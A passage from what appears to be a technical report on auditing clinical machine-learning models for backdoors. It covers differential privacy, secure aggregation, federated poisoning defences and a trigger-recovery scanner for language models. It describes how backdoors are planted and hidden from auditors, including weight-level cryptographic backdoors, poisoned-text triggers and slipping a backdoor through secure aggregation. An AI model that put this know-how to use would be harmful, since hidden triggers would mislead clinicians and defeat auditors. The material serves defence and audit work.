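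An auditor also needs to know how accurate the model is. Suppose a detector finds that a readmission model predicts "low risk" too readily. If the model has an AUROC of 0.55 on the hospital's patients, poor training is enough to explain the result. If it has an AUROC of 0.85 and is well calibrated, that explanation is less likely, and the auditor should look for a natural shortcut or a planted trigger. Without labelled patients or a trustworthy score from the hospital, the auditor can't tell these cases apart. It therefore makes sense to ask the hospital for a federated evaluation before searching for a backdoor, even if the search needs no data.

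### Backdoors that no practical test can find

There are backdoors that no practical detector can find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proves that an attacker can hide a backdoor even from an auditor who has all the weights. The proof covers two kinds of simple two-layer network in which the first layer consists of random numbers and training adjusts only the second. The attacker replaces the random numbers with others that contain a secret pattern. To tell them from ordinary random numbers without knowing the secret, an auditor would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve. The problem is continuous learning with errors for one kind of network and sparse principal component analysis for the other.

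The result therefore depends on the type of network, on the difficulty of these problems and on an attacker who can set the weights directly. Later researchers have weakened the first condition. According to Khilar, one team extended the result to common types of image network, and another described deep networks with backdoors that even an auditor with unlimited computing power would miss.

A company that delivers a finished model can set its weights however it likes, while a hospital employee who adds false records can only influence them through training. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that this difference is fundamental. Kaneko reasons that if training can teach a model to recognise a trigger from poisoned examples, the rule for recognising it must be learnable, so an auditor with the weights should be able to reconstruct it. Khilar's 14 recovered triggers are consistent with this argument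 but don't prove it.

A hospital can also avoid relying on detection. If it trains the model itself and generates its own random numbers, an outside company cannot hide a pattern in them. If it has to buy a finished model, it can try to remove any backdoor without first finding one, for example by training the model further on clean records. Reese and colleagues warn that such repairs may leave part of the backdoor in place and usually reduce accuracy somewhat, even when the model had no backdoor. A hospital without labelled records could not measure that loss.

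## Do privacy protections help or hinder the search for backdoors?

Some hospitals protect patient records during training as well as afterwards. Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the model, so it can also weaken a backdoor that depends on a few poisoned records. Secure aggregation hides what each hospital contributes to a shared model, including any malicious contribution.

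### What differential privacy guarantees

Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in one record, and let M be a training method that uses some randomness. M is differentially private if, for any set S of possible models,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

Most practical methods also allow a small extra probability, δ, which the following calculation leaves out.

*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) extends the limit to k poisoned records by changing one record at a time. Each change can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, so k changes can multiply it by at most e^(kε).

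Suppose a model trained on clean records has a 1% chance of calling a certain patient with the trigger "low risk", and an attacker then poisons ten records. If ε is 0.1, the poisoning can multiply that chance by at most e^1, or about 2.7, which would raise it to about 2.7%. If ε is 1, the maximum factor is e^10, or about 22,000, which puts the limit far above 100% and so provides no protection.

By the same formula, raising the chance from 1% to 100% would take at least ln(100)/ε records, which is 47 when ε is 0.1 and five when ε is 1. A hospital would need an ε of 0.004 to keep the factor at 2.7 against 250 poisoned records, the number that was enough in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. But the formula gives only an upper limit on the chance, so an attack can fail even where the guarantee allows it to succeed.

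### Does private training stop backdoors in practice?

*Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection Via Differential Privacy* (2019) describes the usual method, which adds two operations to each training step. For each record, the computer first calculates a gradient, which is the change to the weights that would reduce the model's error on that record fastest. It then shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, and adds random noise to the sum of the gradients before changing the weights.

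Early studies disagreed about whether differentially private training stops backdoors. Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023), in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, traced much of the disagreement to training settings such as the learning rate and the maximum gradient length. In one of their tests on everyday photographs, the attacker poisoned 10% of one class, and private training with an ε of 2 kept the attack success rate at or below 1%. The privately trained model's accuracy was 88.7%, compared with 91.2% for an ordinary model.

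Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *AMULET*, tried different numbers of poisoned records. They adapted a language model with three billion parameters to judge whether short texts were positive or negative. In some of the 67,349 training texts, they inserted the meaningless word "cf" and changed the label to the one the attacker wanted. These were the attack success rates:

| Poisoned texts | Ordinary training | Private, ε = 8 | Private, ε = 1 |
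|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.9% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100.0% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

Private training almost eliminated a backdoor planted with 67 texts but had no effect on one planted with 3,367. It lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by up to 2.0 percentage points at ε = 8 and up to 7.6 points at ε = 1.

Waheed and colleagues say this pattern follows the group limit. The limit explains why protection weakens as the number of poisoned texts grows, but not why 67 texts failed. With an ε of 1, the limit would allow 67 texts to multiply a probability by up to e^67, a number with 30 digits. The shortened gradients and the noise evidently protected the model far beyond the guarantee. This extra protection would help a hospital facing this attack, but a better attack might succeed with the same 67 records.

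Waheed and colleagues also tested ONION, a filter that deletes words a language model rates as unlikely in context. It kept the attack success rate between 6.8% and 8.3% regardless of how many texts were poisoned, and accuracy fell by about two points. But the trigger word, "cf", is easy to notice. A trigger made of two ordinary laboratory codes on the same day would probably stand out much less.

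### The cost to rare patients

Neither experiment used patient records, so the effect of private training on patients with rare diseases must be inferred. Waheed and colleagues describe the 67 poisoned texts as a small set of outliers that the noise and clipped gradients suppress. Sixty-seven patients with a rare disease would also be a small set of outliers, and the training method cannot distinguish them from poisoned texts, so it could suppress what the model learns from them too. Overall accuracy would hardly show this harm, so a hospital that uses private training should measure the model's accuracy on such patients separately.

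Razmi and colleagues got their best results with another defence, splitting the training data. They trained 200 models on separate parts of the data and had them vote on the labels for a set of public images. They then trained a final model only on the images where enough of the 200 agreed. This worked best with no privacy noise, so the protection came from the splitting and the vote.

A vote can also give a stronger guarantee than the group limit. Suppose 100 models each learn from a separate hundredth of the patients, and 80 of them would classify a patient with the trigger as high risk if all the records were clean. Ten poisoned records can affect at most ten models, so at least 70 will still classify the patient as high risk. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) combines this argument with random noise in the input,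 so the guarantee also covers the small change the trigger makes to the record.

The researchers demonstrated such guarantees on handwritten digits and everyday photographs. They acknowledge that the guarantees can reduce accuracy and that those based on private training require training many models. Splitting the data also leaves each model with fewer rare cases. If a hospital has 50 patients with a disease and divides its records among 100 models, most of the models will be trained on none of those patients.

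### How secure aggregation hides an update

In federated training, each hospital trains a copy of a shared model on its own patients' records and sends the changes in the weights, called an update, to a central server. The server averages the updates and sends out the new model for another round. The records stay in the hospitals, but the updates can reveal whose records were used.

In *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation*, Raggio, Bucher and colleagues (2026) simulated an attack on a model that turns brain MRI scans into synthetic CT scans. Four centres trained the model, and a fifth tested it. The attacker controlled the server and already had the scans it wanted to check. By comparing each scan with a centre's updates, the attacker could tell whether that centre had trained on it, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99.

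Secure aggregation prevents this comparison. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. For a single weight and three hospitals, the calculation might look like this:

| Hospital | Real update | Secret numbers | Server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +50, +20 | 74 |
| B | 7 | −50, +90 | 47 |
| C | −2 | −20, −90 | −112 |
| Total | 9 | 0 | 9 |

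The server gets the correct total but learns nothing else about the three updates. In the brain scan study, secure aggregation reduced the attacker's AUROC to between 0.23 and 0.56 without affecting image quality. Raggio and colleagues call this near-random, but 0.23 is well below 0.5, and an attacker who knew to reverse the scores would reach 0.77. The four centres had only 79 patients between them, so the low figure may be due to chance.

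Raggio and colleagues point out that secure aggregation offers no protection against poisoning. If hospital C's update contains a backdoor, the server sees only the total of 9. *Secure yet fragile* tested backdoors in federated training on small medical images. When the server simply averaged the updates, attack success rates reached 99.93% and 100% on two of the collections.

### Defences that read each hospital's update

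*SpyShield* (Elgharieb, Alexan and colleagues, 2025) reports that most defences against poisoning analyse the individual updates on the server. One of the simplest replaces the average with the median. If five hospitals send 1, 2, 2, 3 and 50 for one weight, the average is 11.6 but the median is 2, so the extreme value has little influence.

Raggio and colleagues tested the median by adding noise to one centre's training scans. With heavy noise, averaging made the shared model useless, while the median restored it almost to normal in most cases. With light noise, the median helped less consistently, perhaps because the damage resembled ordinary differences between centres. The test simulated sabotage rather than a backdoor. But an attacker hiding a backdoor has good reason to make the update look ordinary, so the result with light noise is probably the better guide to how well the median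 would work against backdoors.

*A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats* (Alruwaili and Moulahi, 2026) tests a combination of defences on breast cancer data. The system looks for suspicious updates before updates are combined, limits the influence of any that remain and records hashes of the updates in a tamper-resistant log. The paper reports that the first two measures together significantly reduced the effect of poisoning. The log would help an auditor trace a backdoor to its source.

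An unusual update is only weak evidence of an attack. *Byzantine robust federated learning for heterogeneous brain MRI using multisignal gradient fingerprinting* lists scanner faults, poor calibration and scarce labels among the innocent causes. A children's hospital in a group of adult hospitals would probably send unusual updates in every round, and a filter that removed them would make the model worse for children.

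These defences also conflict with privacy. Adding secret numbers that cancel in the sum hides individual updates, so the server sees only the total and can't calculate a median or pick out an odd update. *CrowdGuard* (2022) describes this masking as incompatible with the leading backdoor defences. Differential privacy causes a similar problem. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that its noise weakens a backdoor but also hides the statistical signs that filters look for.

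### Checking updates without seeing them

Researchers have proposed several ways to check updates while keeping them hidden, such as limiting their size. In a group of 50 hospitals, averaging divides each update by 50, so an attacker may multiply a malicious update by 50 to compensate. A limit on the update's overall length, or norm, prevents this. According to *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026), a hospital can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its hidden update is within the limit, or even that it ran a training step correctly.

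Neither proof rules out a backdoor. An attacker can stay within the limit and push the model a little further in each round, and a hospital that trains correctly on poisoned records can still produce a valid proof. The proofs also take a lot of computing, so their designers tend to keep the statements simple.

Another approach compares groups of hospitals. *SAFELearning* (2021) describes a system that divides participants into random groups in each round and reveals part of each group's total to the server. If 50 hospitals form ten groups of five, a single malicious update may make one total stand out. The groups change every round, so repeated alarms could narrow down the source. But a total from five hospitals reveals much more about each one than a total from 50.

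*CrowdGuard* uses hardware enclaves to keep models and data hidden while participants check one another's models for backdoors using their own data. This allows the detailed checks that secure aggregation prevents, but the participants have to trust the hardware.

The server may be dishonest too. Under secure aggregation, it could leave out a hospital's update without anyone noticing. *Repurposing Backdoors for Good* (Qin, Yang and Tang, 2026) proposes that a hospital plant a harmless backdoor in its update, then check whether the combined model responds to the trigger. If it does, the server included the update. The backdoor soon fades as training continues. On one image network, this check was more than 1,000 times as fast as cryptographic checks. The method also illustrates the problem for auditors, because a hospital could presumably plant a harmful backdoor through secure aggregation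 in the same way.

### Finding triggers in memorised text

Memorisation is a privacy risk, but it can also help an auditor to find a backdoor. A canary and a backdoor are both associations that somebody planted in the training data, and a language model may have memorised the text that contains them. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner that tries to recover this text. It needs the model's weights but no training data, and it works in four steps:

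1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's message and let it continue the text. Repeat this with 510 different settings for choosing the next word.
2. Look for strings of characters that keep recurring in the results.
3. Put each candidate string in front of a few ordinary questions. A trigger tends to make the model's output more predictable and unlike its usual answer, and the model pays the trigger little attention while processing the question.
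4. Take the ten best candidates and check whether any of them clearly changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence, and five of six that made it write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. It often didn't need the whole trigger, because part of it could set off many of the backdoors.

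The method depends on the model producing the poisoned text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive messages about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts related to the backdoor, and even that one would not have activated it. This tested the scanner's premise, not the full scanner. The trigger was also a type of message rather than a fixed phrase, and Bullwinkel and colleagues say their work focuses on fixed triggers.

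### Would the scan work on a clinical model?

Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test a clinical model or one with differential privacy, so the following is inference. Their scanner also extracts clean training examples. On a model trained on hospital notes, those examples could be passages about real patients, as when the Yale models reproduced names and dates. An outside auditor running the scan would then be doing the kind of extraction that privacy rules are meant to prevent.

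The hospital could run the scanner on its own computers and release only the result. Even a list of candidate triggers could be sensitive, because a string that recurs in the output might be a patient's name. Staff would need to read the list before sending it to anyone.

Training that prevents memorisation might also stop the scanner from finding backdoors, because the scanner's first step looks for training text that the model can reproduce. Private training also weakens small backdoors, so what matters is whether the scanner can find those that survive. With 3,367 poisoned texts, Waheed and colleagues' backdoor worked almost perfectly despite an ε of 1. Differential privacy limits what a model retains from one record much more than what it learns from thousands, so the model might still produce the trigger, and the scanner might still find it. With a few hundred poisoned texts, the backdoor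 worked about half the time, and it is harder to guess whether the model would reproduce enough text to reveal it.

A hospital could find out whether privacy protections help or hinder its search by planting backdoors with different numbers of records in privately trained copies of its model and scanning each copy. The number of records also matters in canary tests. If each canary appears in only one record, a good result shows little about a backdoor planted with hundreds of records. This is another reason to repeat some canaries many times, as Carlini and colleagues recommend.

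### Can an outsider verify that training was private?

Outsiders can't confirm a developer's claim of differential privacy just by querying the model. Bell, Thudi and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* by describing a system that passes every such test by outsiders but can still leak all its training data. Their proof uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The developer programs the system to return the training data if a query contains a valid signature, and otherwise to answer like a privately trained model. An auditor without the key can't forge a signature, and so will never trigger the leak.

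The same trick works when auditors can submit whole datasets for training and examine the resulting models. In both cases, the proof assumes that signatures cannot be forged. The auditor therefore needs evidence about the training.

Bell and colleagues have the developer commit to the training records, so that it can't change them later, and then prove each stage of training without revealing the records or the model. Earlier proofs covered nearly every training step. The new method checks only that each stage ended close to the best possible solution and that the developer added the right amount of noise. Checking a solution takes less work than finding one. The average gradient is zero at the best solution, so the verifier only needs to confirm that it is small, using each record once.

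For a simple model trained on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, verification took about three hours on a laptop, compared with roughly 100 hours for the earlier approach. Training the model took less than 20 seconds on a graphics processor, so the proof still takes far longer than the training. With this version of the software, only the verifier who takes part can rely on the proof, although the underlying method could produce a record that anyone can check.

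The method doesn't yet work for neural networks because it requires a convex model, such as logistic regression, where training can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Bell and colleagues suggest using it for the last layer of a network. In a system like the one at SickKids, that might cover the small classifiers for the 74 clinical questions, but not the main network, which was trained on the same children's records.

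An auditor could use a verified ε to calculate how many poisoned records the privacy guarantee covers, but not to determine whether the training data contained any.
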